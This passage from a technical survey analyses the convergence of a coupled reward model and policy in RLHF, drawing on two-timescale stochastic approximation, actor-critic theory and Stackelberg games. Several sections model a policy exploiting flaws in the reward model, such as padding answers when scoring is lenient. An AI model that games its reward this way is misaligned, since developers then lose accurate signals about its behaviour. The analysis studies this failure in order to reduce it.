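Halving the ratio of the policy's step size to the reward model's takes eight times as many steps. By step 10,000 the reward model learns about 22 times as fast as the policy, and reaching 100 times as fast would take a million steps. Meanwhile, the policy almost stops learning. Its step sizes add up to 7.5 over the first 1,000 steps but only 2.3 over the next 9,000.

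The growing separation is not always useful. The exploitation model in the previous section settled fastest at an update ratio of about 14, which this schedule passes around step 2,700.

A run with a critic has three learners. *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) extends the theorem to any number of learners, provided that each one's step size becomes negligible compared with that of the next faster learner. For step sizes that are powers of $n$, the conditions on the sums restrict the exponents to between $1/2$ and 1, so three exponents must be close together. With exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each learner's step size would still be 0.16 times that of the next faster learner at step 10,000.

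### Rates of convergence

Borkar's theorem does not give a convergence rate. For linear $f$ and $g$, Konda and Tsitsiklis found that the slow learner's squared error is eventually proportional to its step size $b_n$, while the fast learner's squared lag is proportional to $a_n$. To calculate the slow error, they set the fast update, including its noise, to zero, solve for $x$, and substitute the result into the slow update.

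In the exploitation model, the fast update is $e-r+W$ and the slow one is $e-4r+V$, where $W$ and $V$ are noise with variances $\sigma_W^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$. Setting the first to zero gives $r=e+W$, and the slow update becomes $-3e-4W+V$. With $b_n=1/n$, the variance of $e$ is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+16\,\sigma_W^2}{5n}$$

If both variances are 1, the standard deviation at step 10,000 is 0.018 for exploitation and 0.033 for the reward model's lag under the schedule in the table. The formula does not contain $a_n$ because two effects cancel: a faster reward model has noisier scores, but the policy averages over more of its fluctuations. The noise in the reward model's updates still counts 16 times as much as the noise in the policy's updates. In this model, therefore, larger batches of labels would reduce the policy's error, but a higher learning rate for the reward model would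 not.

Nonlinear learners are harder to analyse. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance* (Doan, 2020) proves that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-2/3}$ after $k$ steps. The proof assumes Lipschitz functions, independent noise and strong monotonicity, meaning that the pull towards each resting point is at least proportional to the distance from it. The initial ratio of the step sizes must also be below a bound that depends on the Lipschitz and monotonicity constants.

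The exponent $2/3$ comes from a trade-off between two terms in the bound, $a_k b_k$ and $b_k^3/a_k^2$. The first reflects the fast learner's noise and grows with its step size. The second reflects the movement of the settled value, which a fast learner with small steps cannot follow closely. The two terms are equal when $a_k^3=b_k^2$, which gives the schedule in the table when $b_k$ is proportional to $1/k$. At a rate of $k^{-2/3}$, reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of $1/k$.

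Doan returned to the problem in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) and reached $1/k$ by changing the algorithm. Each learner keeps a running average of its noisy updates and moves along that average instead of the latest sample. For the fast learner, in the notation used here,

$$u_{k+1} = (1-\lambda_k)\,u_k + \lambda_k\big(f(x_k,y_k)+M_{k+1}\big), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k u_{k+1}$$

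up to the timing of the average. Momentum in common optimisers has the same form, although Doan's result depends on particular choices of $\lambda_k$ and the step sizes.

The original updates can also reach a rate of $1/k$. *Finite-Time Decoupled Convergence in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Han, Li and Zhang, 2026) lists several such results. The first, by Shen and Chen (2022), requires the settled value to have a Lipschitz derivative and uses step sizes in a constant ratio. Two papers from 2025 removed that smoothness condition.

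Han and colleagues study when the slow learner's convergence rate does not depend on the fast learner's step size, a property they call decoupled convergence, which holds in the linear case. Their main condition is local linearity, which requires $f$ and $g$ to be close to linear functions near the solution, with errors that shrink faster than the distance to it. If those errors are quadratic, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ shrink as $n^{-p}$ and $n^{-q}$, decoupling holds when $q/p$ is between 1 and 1.5. The schedule in the table has a ratio of exactly 1.5, at the edge of this range. Doan's first theorem guarantees only a rate of $k^{-2/3}$ for this schedule, but with local linearity the policy's squared error shrinks as $1/k$.

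The linearity condition excludes sharp corners, and an invented policy equation shows why they matter:

$$y' = -y + |x-\xi(y)|$$

Noise makes the reward model's lag $x-\xi(y)$ positive about as often as negative. With a linear response, these lags would average out, but the absolute value pushes $y$ upwards in both cases, by an average amount proportional to $\sqrt{a_n}$. The policy's squared error then shrinks only as fast as $a_n$. Something similar could happen to a policy that responds more strongly when the reward model overrates an answer than when it underrates one. Han and colleagues prove that nonlinearity in $g$ can slow the policy's convergence even when $f$ and the settled value are linear.

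### Boundedness and dependent samples

Condition 7 is awkward because it concerns the outcome of training, which we want to predict. For a single learner, Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a condition on the equations. They take the limit of the rescaled function $h(c\theta)/c$ as $c$ grows, which describes how the system behaves when the parameters are large. If every solution of the differential equation for this limiting function converges to zero, large parameters shrink, so the sequence stays bounded. Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar (2017) extended this result to two timescales for independent noise.

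In much of reinforcement learning, however, each sample depends on the one before, as successive frames of a game do. The samples then form a Markov chain, and the noise no longer averages to zero given the past. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both boundedness and convergence for this case. Previous proofs had either forced the parameters back into a fixed region after each update or assumed that the fast learner has no effect on the slow one. The new proof rests on the inequality

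$$\|x_n\| \le K\Big(1+\max_{i\le n}\|y_i\|\Big)$$

where $K$ can differ from run to run. Most earlier work compared the fast learner with the slow learner's current value. Comparing it with the largest value so far gives a weaker bound, which is easier to prove and still sufficient. The chain must have a unique long-run distribution, but its states can range over an unbounded space.

Many RLHF runs don't need this extension. If the policy generates fresh answers to randomly drawn prompts for each update, the noise has zero mean given the past, as condition 4 requires. The noise can depend on the past when the reward model trains on stored comparisons of answers from older policies. The theorem still doesn't cover this case, because the stored answers depend on earlier values of $y$, while Mahadevan and colleagues assume a Markov chain that runs independently of the learners.

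Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, obtains boundedness by a different route. The proof tracks a weighted sum $V_n$ of measures of the slow learner's error and the fast learner's lag, like the one Hauswirth and colleagues used for systems without noise. The expected next value of this sum satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}\mid \text{past}] \le (1+p_n)V_n + q_n - s_n$$

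with nonnegative $p_n$, $q_n$ and $s_n$. The terms $p_n$ and $q_n$ come from noise and bias, and $s_n$ from the pull towards the resting point. A 1971 theorem by Robbins and Siegmund shows that $V_n$ converges with probability 1 if the sums of $p_n$ and $q_n$ are finite. Since a convergent sequence is bounded, condition 7 becomes a conclusion. Probabilists call a process that never rises on average a supermartingale, hence the name "martingale approach".

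Vidyasagar's theorem also allows biased noise, as long as the bias fades quickly enough, and noise whose variance grows at a limited rate. If the bias persists, for example because raters consistently favour confident answers, it becomes part of $f$ and the pair converges to a different point.

With unbiased noise of bounded variance, the squared error shrinks faster than $t^{-\eta}$ for every $\eta$ below 1, which is almost $1/t$. This rate comes from step sizes $b_n$ proportional to $n^{-1}$ and $a_n$ proportional to $n^{-(1-\Delta)}$, with $\Delta$ arbitrarily small. If $\Delta=0.05$ and both step sizes start at 1, the ratio $b_n/a_n$ is still 0.63 at step 10,000 and takes $10^{20}$ steps to reach 0.1, so its convergence to zero is irrelevant to any real run. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the fast part and the reduced system both converge exponentially to their equilibria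 from any starting point.

### The conditions in large-model training

Developers often keep learning rates constant or reduce them over a run of fixed length, so the conditions on the infinite sums don't apply. With constant steps, the learners fluctuate around the solution instead of converging. In the rating example, a constant step size $a$ leaves an error variance of $a\sigma^2/(2-a)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rating. At $a=0.01$, the estimate is never more precise than an average of 199 ratings. But it can keep adjusting to changes in the raters' standards, whereas an estimate with shrinking steps adjusts more and more slowly.

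A constant ratio is less of a problem. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that their error formulas for linear systems change smoothly when $b_n/a_n$ tends to a small positive constant instead of zero. Learning rates like Wolf and colleagues', if both stay fixed, keep the ratio at 0.1 throughout, while the schedule in the table reaches 0.1 only at step 1,000. Whether 0.1 is small enough depends on the threshold for the particular pair, which can't be ignored when the ratio doesn't tend to zero.

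Han and colleagues' conditions also allow constant step sizes. In the locally linear case with quadratic errors, their bound on the policy's squared error settles at a sum of terms proportional to $b$, $a^2$ and $a^3/b$. The third term becomes larger than the first once $a$ exceeds roughly $b^{2/3}$. For $b=10^{-6}$, this threshold is $a=10^{-4}$, so the reward model could be about 100 times as fast as the policy before its noise dominated the bound. The unknown constants could change this figure a great deal, but the bound suggests that an update ratio can be too large as well as too small.

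These calculations assume plain gradient steps. Most large-model training uses adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If the policy's gradients shrink to a tenth of their size, plain gradient descent slows down tenfold, but Adam soon restores much of the speed. The actual update ratio can therefore change while both learning rates stay fixed. Condition 2 refers to step sizes fixed in advance, whereas Adam's depend on the data. Rescaling by fixed positive factors would not stop a reward model with a strictly convex loss from settling against a fixed policy, but it could destabilise the coupled pair by changing the update ratio. Momentum adds variables with their own timescales, and Deb and Bhatnagar analyse some momentum methods as systems of three or four learners.

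Condition 5 can fail because there are too many settled values or none. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network leaves its scores unchanged, so different parameters can represent the same reward model. Working with scores instead of parameters again avoids this problem, but a large network's loss may also have minima with different scores. There may be no settled value if the dataset is finite and the reward model can fit every comparison. The Bradley-Terry loss then keeps falling as the score gaps grow, roughly with the logarithm of training time. Weight decay or noisy fresh labels can restore a finite optimum. Without them, the pull towards a resting point fades, which also violates the stronger assumptions of Doan and Vidyasagar.

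More of the theorem holds when the policy is the only learner with several resting points. The first stage of the proof doesn't use condition 6, so the reward model's lag still goes to zero, even if the policy never settles. The policy's behavior is less certain. Mahadevan and colleagues first show that the learners approach a bounded invariant set, which solutions of the differential equation never leave, then use uniqueness to reduce that set to a point. Without uniqueness, the set could contain several equilibria or a cycle. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales: The General Case* (Borkar, 2024) analyses pairs in which either learner, or both, may fail to converge. Vidyasagar acknowledges that the martingale approach works poorly when there are multiple solutions.

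Deep networks also do not satisfy the Lipschitz condition over their whole parameter space. In a network with several layers, doubling all the weights can multiply the output by much more than two, so the rescaled functions in the boundedness proofs may have no limit. Developers can still impose boundedness by restricting the parameters to a fixed region, but the reward model and policy may then converge to a point on the region's boundary.

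The theorem also assumes that both learners update at every step. Under periodic refitting, the reward model's step size is zero while the policy trains, so the reward model is the slower learner during that time, whatever its learning rate during a refit. The theorem fits online refitting more closely.

Finally, real runs are short, and although finite-time bounds such as Doan's hold at every step, their constants can be enormous. For the exploitation model, Doan's first theorem requires the reward model to start at least six times as fast as the policy, and the policy's initial step-size constant to be at least $2/3$. Even with the smallest step sizes allowed and noise of variance 1, the constant multiplying $k^{-2/3}$ exceeds $10^{100}$. Konda and Tsitsiklis's formula gives a squared error of about 0.0003 for the same model after 10,000 steps of the schedule in the table. Developers can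 learn from how these errors scale with the step sizes, but not from the bound's numerical value.

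## Actor-critic methods: the closest well-studied pair of coupled learners

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the "actor", together with a critic that estimates how much reward the policy will earn. The policy trains on the critic's estimates, and the critic learns the value of a policy that keeps changing, so the two are coupled much like the policy and reward model in RLHF. *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda, 2002) traces the design to 1983 work on balancing a pole, and mathematicians have analysed it since the 1990s. PPO is an actor-critic method, so the theory also applies directly to the critic inside many RLHF runs.

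### One actor-critic step

In state $s$, the policy takes an action $u$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from $s$ onwards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The critic holds an estimate $V$ of this value, and each step yields a temporal-difference error:

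$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the gap between what the critic predicted for $s$ and what it predicts one step later, with the actual reward included. Both learners use it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + a_n\,\delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + b_n\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u\mid s)$$

If $V(s)=5$, $V(s')=6$, $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, then $\delta=1.4$. With $a_n=0.1$, the critic raises its estimate for $s$ to 5.14, and the policy makes $u$ more likely in that state.

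The policy's update follows from the policy gradient theorem. Up to a constant, the gradient of expected reward is the average of $Q^\pi(s,u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,u)$ is the value of taking $u$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action from $Q^\pi(s,u)$ leaves this average unchanged, because the action probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ reduces the noise. If the critic is accurate, $\delta$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference $Q^\pi(s,u)-V^\pi(s)$.

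An outdated critic can move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy can stop for a reward of 1 or continue to a second state, where a good action earns 2 and a bad one earns nothing. When the critic last learned the second state's value, the policy chose the good action 25% of the time, so the estimate is 0.5. The policy now chooses it 80% of the time, and the true value is 1.6. The update still makes continuing less likely, because 0.5 is less than 1. Averaging over more samples doesn't help, because they all use the same outdated estimate.

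Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, bound the damage for a policy that moves a fraction $b_n$ of the way towards the action the critic rates best:

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_{n+1}}\| \le \big(1-b_n(1-\gamma)\big)\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_n}\| + \frac{2b_n}{1-\gamma}\|Q_n-Q^{\pi_n}\|$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the best possible policy, $Q_n$ is the critic's estimate, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest error over all states and actions. If the critic's error stays at $e$, the policy's shortfall settles at no more than $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $200e$ when $\gamma=0.9$. At that $\gamma$, with rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound is trivial once $e$ reaches 0.05. The policy's step size cancels out of the bound, so slowing the policy helps only by giving the critic time to become more accurate.

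### Why the critic usually learns faster

Konda and Borkar gave the first rigorous two-timescale analysis in the 1990s, with the critic as the fast learner. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) explain in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that this arrangement imitates policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between computing the value of a fixed policy and using that value to improve the policy. A fast critic nearly finishes computing the value before the policy has changed much. In the terms of Borkar's theorem, the critic's settled value is the value function of the current policy, and the reduced system is a policy that follows its true gradient, apart from any error due to limits on what the critic can represent.

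This order also makes the critic's problem easier. While the policy is nearly fixed, the critic's average update is linear in its estimates, so methods designed for linear critics are valid. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that this advantage matters less now that most critics are neural networks.

The critic needs to learn only part of the value function. Konda and Tsitsiklis show in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* that its features should ideally span a subspace determined by the policy's parameters. The policy gradient is the expected product of $Q^\pi$ and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so any component of $Q^\pi$ uncorrelated with every entry of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has no effect on the gradient. Similarly, an error in a reward model can distort the next policy update only if it correlates with some change the policy can make.

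*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy's parameters enter a safe region by a chosen step and stay there. This guarantee is closer to what a developer needs than one of convergence after infinitely many steps, but it assumes a linear critic.

### The reversed scheme: a fast policy and a slow critic

Bhatnagar and colleagues swap the speeds and call the result critic-actor. It imitates value iteration, which never evaluates a policy in full. Value iteration repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best that one action can achieve according to the current values:

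$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_u\, \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The critic changes so slowly that the fast policy can shift almost all its probability to the action with the highest estimated value. This performs the maximisation in the Bellman optimality equation, and the slow critic then moves its estimates towards the right-hand side of that equation. An error in $V(s')$ is multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ when it passes into $V(s)$, so the estimates converge even though the critic always lags behind the policy.

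The convergence proof covers a finite table of states and actions, and it requires the algorithm to update every entry at least some fixed fraction of the time. The algorithm also keeps each policy parameter within $[-\theta_0,\theta_0]$. If $\theta_0$ is large enough, the critic and policy come as close to the optimum as desired, with probability 1. The permitted step sizes include $a_n=1/(n+1)$ for the critic and $b_n=\log(n+2)/(n+2)$ for the policy. With these choices, the policy's step size is only about 18 times the critic's after 100 million updates.

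The reversal would not work in the exploitation model, because its policy has no value to settle at when the penalty is held fixed. A KL penalty gives an RLHF policy such a value, but RLHF has no discount factor to guarantee that successive refits shrink the reward model's errors.

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two schemes on grid worlds, where an agent moves between cells. They averaged five runs of 100 million steps for each setting. The step sizes shrank as a power of the number of updates, and the table gives the critic's exponent. Value error is the distance between the critic's estimates and the optimal values.

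| States | Critic's exponent, actor-critic / critic-actor | Value error, actor-critic / critic-actor | Average reward, actor-critic / critic-actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 / 1 | 79.3 / 17.6 | 91.6 / 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 41.3 / 41.5 | 91.7 / 92.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 80.9 / 21.9 | 91.7 / 91.7 |
| 400 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 24.8 / 23.4 | 86.5 / 86.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 370.1 / 155.5 | 88.7 / 88.8 |

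Critic-actor's much lower value error in three settings is probably due to the critic's step size. Where both critics had the same exponent, their errors were nearly equal. If each of the 1,000 states received about 100,000 updates, exponents of 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 and 1 give final step sizes of about 0.022, 0.0056, 0.0014 and 0.001. Noise in an estimate grows roughly with the square root of the step size. Scaling from an error of 80 at the largest step size predicts errors of 40, 20 and 17 at the others, and the measured errors were about 41, 22 and 18. The differences in value error thus mostly reflect noise in the critic, and the rewards hardly differ.

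Value errors were much larger in two further settings, with linear and neural-network critics, but the two schemes were within 2% of each other. Computing time was also about the same. In a separate test with linear features for both learners, critic-actor did better than actor-critic and about as well as Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values directly. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that neither scheme is clearly better.

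*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) narrows the separation even further. After $n$ steps, the two step sizes differ only by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, which is about 4.3 when $n$ is 100 million. The number of samples the algorithm needs matches the best results for learners whose step sizes keep a constant ratio.

### Convergence without full separation

Slowing the policy increases the number of samples needed. *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2022) explains why by comparison with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Over $T$ steps of size $T^{-u}$, the average squared gradient falls as the larger of $T^{-u}$ and $T^{-(1-u)}$, so the best rate is $T^{-1/2}$, at $u=1/2$. If the policy is slowed to $u=0.6$, the rate is only $T^{-0.4}$, and bringing the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ takes on the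 order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples instead of $\epsilon^{-2}$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and equal constants, that is ten times as many.

Olshevsky and Gharesifard prove that the faster rate is possible with step sizes $1/\sqrt t$ for the critic and $c/\sqrt t$ for the policy, where $c$ is a suitable constant. Their theorem rests on seven assumptions:

1. Costs are bounded.
2. Under every policy, the states approach their long-run distribution at a common exponential rate.
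3. The policy depends smoothly on its parameters.
4. The critic is linear, and its features are bounded and not redundant.
5. With any policy held fixed, the settled critic has an average error of at most $\Delta$.
6. Every policy explores enough for the critic to converge at a rate of at least some $\mu>0$.
7. The algorithm keeps the critic's parameters in a bounded region that contains all its settled values.

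The squared policy gradient and squared critic error, averaged over the last half of the run, are then both of order $\Delta^2+\mu^{-1}/\sqrt t$. If the critic can represent every value function exactly, both averages go to zero, and reducing them to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\mu^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

The proof bounds each learner's error in terms of the other's, then combines the bounds using a small-gain argument. Bounding the policy's error is easy because an accurate critic gives the policy nearly correct gradients. Bounding the critic's error is harder because a policy near a stationary point can still move a long way if the critic's estimates are wrong, and this moves the critic's target. The resulting relationship is nonlinear, so the proof needs a nonlinear small-gain theorem. It also assumes fresh, independent samples for each learner, which in practice may require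 many environment steps per sample.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) removes the need for independent samples. Its algorithm follows a single trajectory, allows infinitely many states and updates the policy, the critic and an estimate of the average reward from each step. The policy's step size is $c/\sqrt T$, and the other two step sizes are $1/\sqrt T$. The assumptions are similar, with an additional smoothness condition on how the long-run distribution of states changes with the policy. The mean squared errors of the critic and the average-reward estimate, and the mean squared norm of the policy gradient, then fall as $\log^2 T/\sqrt T$, down to a floor set by the linear critic's approximation error.

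One of the conditions on the ratio $c$ works out to

$$c \le \frac{\lambda}{40\,B\,L_*}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the critic converges for a fixed policy, $L_*$ how far its settled value moves when the policy moves, and $B$ how strongly its errors affect the policy's updates. Hauswirth and colleagues' bound for physical controllers combines the same three kinds of quantity. A second condition arises from the average-reward estimate and can be much stricter. With $\lambda=0.1$ and every other constant set to 1, the displayed condition requires the critic to be 400 times as fast as the policy, and the second requires about 25,600 times. "Single-timescale" therefore means that the ratio stays constant, and the constant may still be tiny. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

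Both papers guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that, with a finite table of states, the same result implies that about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's reward. Later work had reduced this to $\epsilon^{-3}$, and the 2026 paper reaches $\epsilon^{-2}$, which no algorithm can beat. Its method adds a form of momentum to the critic and trains the critic on random samples from a buffer of recent experience. Larger batches from the current policy would reduce sampling noise, but not the variance caused by the policy's changing distribution. Samples from earlier policies reduce that variance. This is also a reason to keep recent comparisons when refitting a reward model.

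Hamza and Chen achieve nearly the same rate with a much weaker exploration assumption. They assume only that some policy can reach every state from every other, and the algorithm never has to find that policy. The critic learns from data collected by a separate, fixed policy. Convergence requires the ratio $b/a$ to be below a threshold that depends on the problem. In their bound for constant step sizes, the noise term is proportional to $a^2/b$, up to a logarithmic factor, so doubling the critic's speed at a fixed policy speed quadruples the noise term.

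| Result | Policy and critic step sizes | Guarantee | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | $c/\sqrt t$ and $1/\sqrt t$ | Squared gradient below $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Chen and Zhao | $c/\sqrt T$ and $1/\sqrt T$ | Squared gradient below $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms |
| Kumar and colleagues | Both proportional to $k^{-1/2}$ | Reward within $\epsilon$ of the optimum | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
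| Hamza and Chen | Both proportional to $1/n$ | Values within $\epsilon$ of the optimum | $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms |

These rates omit very large constants. Even in the more favourable version of Hamza and Chen's algorithm, the sample bound contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, which is $10^{14}$ at $\gamma=0.9$. They expect that better proofs could reduce this factor.

A constant ratio can work because the critic's target slows down by itself. Hamza and Chen show that if the policy moves towards the action with the highest critic value, each policy update moves the target by at most an amount proportional to the policy's step size times the two learners' remaining errors. The target therefore moves less as the errors shrink, and the critic can catch up without its step size growing ever larger relative to the policy's.

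### Delayed updates and target networks

Olshevsky and Gharesifard observe that practitioners almost always use small, fixed step sizes for both learners. Practitioners can still slow the policy by updating it less often. In the extreme case, they train the critic almost to convergence before each policy update, which makes the analysis simple but wastes data. Chen and Zhao point out that the critic then estimates each policy's value from scratch, although consecutive policies have similar values. Deep reinforcement learning uses milder delays. The TD3 algorithm, for example, normally updates its policy once for every two critic updates, a much smaller separation than the one in Borkar's theorem.

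Target networks address a different instability. The critic's training target, $r+\gamma V(s')$, contains the critic's own prediction, so every update also changes the target. A target network is a slowly updated copy $\bar V$ that supplies the prediction instead:

$$\bar V \leftarrow (1-\tau)\bar V + \tau V, \qquad \delta = r+\gamma \bar V(s')-V(s)$$

With $\tau=0.005$, a common setting, the copy lags the critic by about 200 updates. This lag makes the critic's learning more stable but slower, which reduces the timescale separation that delayed policy updates create. The copy is in effect another coupled variable. Olshevsky and Gharesifard mention an earlier analysis of actor-critic with a target network that uses three timescales and needs about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples.

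A reward model trained on human labels doesn't need a target network, because the labels don't contain its own predictions. Freezing the reward model for a block of policy training acts like a target network for the policy, because it keeps the policy's objective fixed.

### Where a reward model differs from a critic

A critic estimates the value of the current policy, so its target changes with the policy. The raters' preferences can stay the same throughout training. If a reward model could represent them exactly and had enough varied data, its settled value would be the same for every policy. In Chen and Zhao's notation, $L_*$ would be zero, and the policy would not disturb the reward model at any update ratio. A reward model's target moves only because of misspecification or gaps in its data.

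That movement may be small, but it is harder to bound. Under the standard assumptions, a critic's target changes smoothly with the policy, but in the answer-length example, the slope of the best linear reward model changes sign as answers grow from 100 to 500 words. The exploration assumption is also harder to satisfy. As a policy's answers become more alike, comparisons between them give less information about other kinds of answers. This lowers the reward model's equivalent of $\lambda$, which in turn lowers the largest safe value of $c$.

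In practice, the critic and the reward model differ most in how they get data. Every rollout gives the critic new data without extra labeling, including actual rewards that contradict its overestimates. When a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, its rollouts only produce more high scores, which go uncorrected until someone labels the answers. Comparing 100,000 answers in 50,000 pairs would take about 55 hours at 900 comparisons an hour, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, and long written answers take longer to compare.

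A slow policy has worse sample complexity because it uses more samples, and these results weight all samples equally. In RLHF, additional policy steps use computation, while additional labels take people's time. This weakens the case against slowing the policy, since more policy steps may well be worthwhile if they allow the reward model to keep up with fewer labels.

### Three coupled learners

The critic in an RLHF run tracks both the reward model and the policy, so refitting the reward model immediately makes the critic outdated, even if the policy hasn't changed. Chen and Zhao's stricter condition for the average-reward estimate suggests that adding a learner can considerably tighten the limits on the update ratio, although their estimate is much simpler than a reward model.

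Even a refit that leaves every preference unchanged can bias the policy's updates. Suppose it adds 2 to all scores, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the score arrives only when the answer ends. If the policy ends its answer, $\delta$ includes the new score and is 2 higher than before, but if it continues, $\delta$ includes only the critic's old estimates and doesn't change. This overstates the benefit of stopping, so the policy learns to write shorter answers until the critic adjusts to the new scores. Subtracting 2 would have the opposite effect. Recentring the scores after each refit removes this error, but not errors caused by real changes in the scores.

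The size of the bias depends on how the policy uses the critic. If each update uses the whole answer's score and subtracts the critic's estimate only as a baseline, an outdated critic adds noise but no bias. PPO usually blends this approach with the one-step error $\delta$, so some bias remains. Developers could pause policy updates after a refit and train the critic alone until its error returns to its previous level. They could also use a method without a critic, such as GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The current reward model scores all of these answers, so a refit can't make the average outdated.

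## How the update ratio decides which learner adapts to which

When one learner updates much faster than the other, the fast learner adapts to the slow one, which barely changes in the meantime. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. The slow learner is the leader and the fast learner is the follower. The reward model therefore follows the policy if developers refit it quickly, but leads if the policy nearly converges between refits.

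In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best choice given that the follower will respond as well as possible, and the follower makes that response. This equilibrium depends on who leads, unlike a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

### A two-by-two game

In an invented game, the policy writes either concise or padded answers, and the reward model is either lenient or strict about length. The first number in each cell is the policy's payoff, and the second measures the reward model's accuracy.

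| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Padded | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose each learner tries both of its options for a while and keeps the one with the higher average payoff. If the reward model adapts within a day and the policy changes once a month, the policy's payoff from a month of padding is almost zero, because the reward model soon becomes strict. Its payoff from a month of concise answers is about 2, so the pair settles on concise answers and lenient scoring.

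When the policy is the faster learner instead, a month of lenient scoring gives the reward model an accuracy near 0, because the policy soon starts padding its answers. A month of strict scoring gives it about 2. The pair therefore settles on concise answers and strict scoring, with payoffs of 1 and 2, which are both lower than the 2 and 3 they get when the reward model is faster.

If the reward model and the policy update at equal speeds, they may never settle. When they take turns responding to each other's latest choice, the policy's padded answers lead to strict scoring by the reward model, then to concise answers, then to lenient scoring, and then to padding again.

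Updating slowly isn't enough to make the policy a leader. If a slow policy compares its options under the reward model's current setting, it will start padding whenever scoring is lenient, because padding then earns 3 instead of 2, and it will repeat the same cycle more slowly. To settle, the policy has to compare options by what each earns after the reward model has responded.

The advantage can also shift if the learners can mix their options, so that each does better as the leader. A slow policy could pad just under half of its answers, too few to make strict scoring worthwhile, and get about 2.5 while the reward model gets 1.5. A slow reward model could be strict slightly more than half the time and get about 2.5 while the policy gets 1.5.

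### Classifiers and the people they judge

Loan applicants sometimes open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Research on strategic classification studies such behaviour. It long assumed that people respond to a new classifier immediately, which makes the classifier the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) let both sides learn over time and showed that their relative update frequencies determine who leads. An online platform can retrain a spam filter every few hours, while spammers might change their emails once a week. The spammers are then the leaders, because their success depends on the retrained filter.

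In their model, the slow side updates once per round and the fast side $k$ times. As $k$ grows, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, whether that is the classifier or the people it judges. The proof for a faster classifier assumes that people do about as well over time as they would with the best fixed choice, given the classifier's response to that choice, which means they learn to anticipate retraining.

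Training a slowly updated classifier also requires accounting for how people will respond to it. The algorithm for this case deploys a slightly altered classifier in each round, waits for people to respond, and uses the resulting loss to choose the next one. Over $T$ rounds, its average excess loss shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$.

The number of fast updates per round can stay fixed if the fast learner follows the gradient of a sufficiently curved objective and starts each round where it finished the last. For example, 45 updates per round are enough if the largest curvature is 10 times the constant that sets the speed of convergence and the step size is half the permitted maximum. If the learner started each round from an arbitrary point, the extra loss would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This favours continuing to train the fast learner over restarting it, whereas the periodic scheme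 of Asghari and colleagues restarts both models.

Zrnic and colleagues then asked who gains. In their linear regression example, people can shift their features by a distance of up to $B$ to raise the outcome that the model predicts for them. With $B=2$ and a true coefficient vector of length 1, their formulas give these results:

| | Model leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 2 | 1 |
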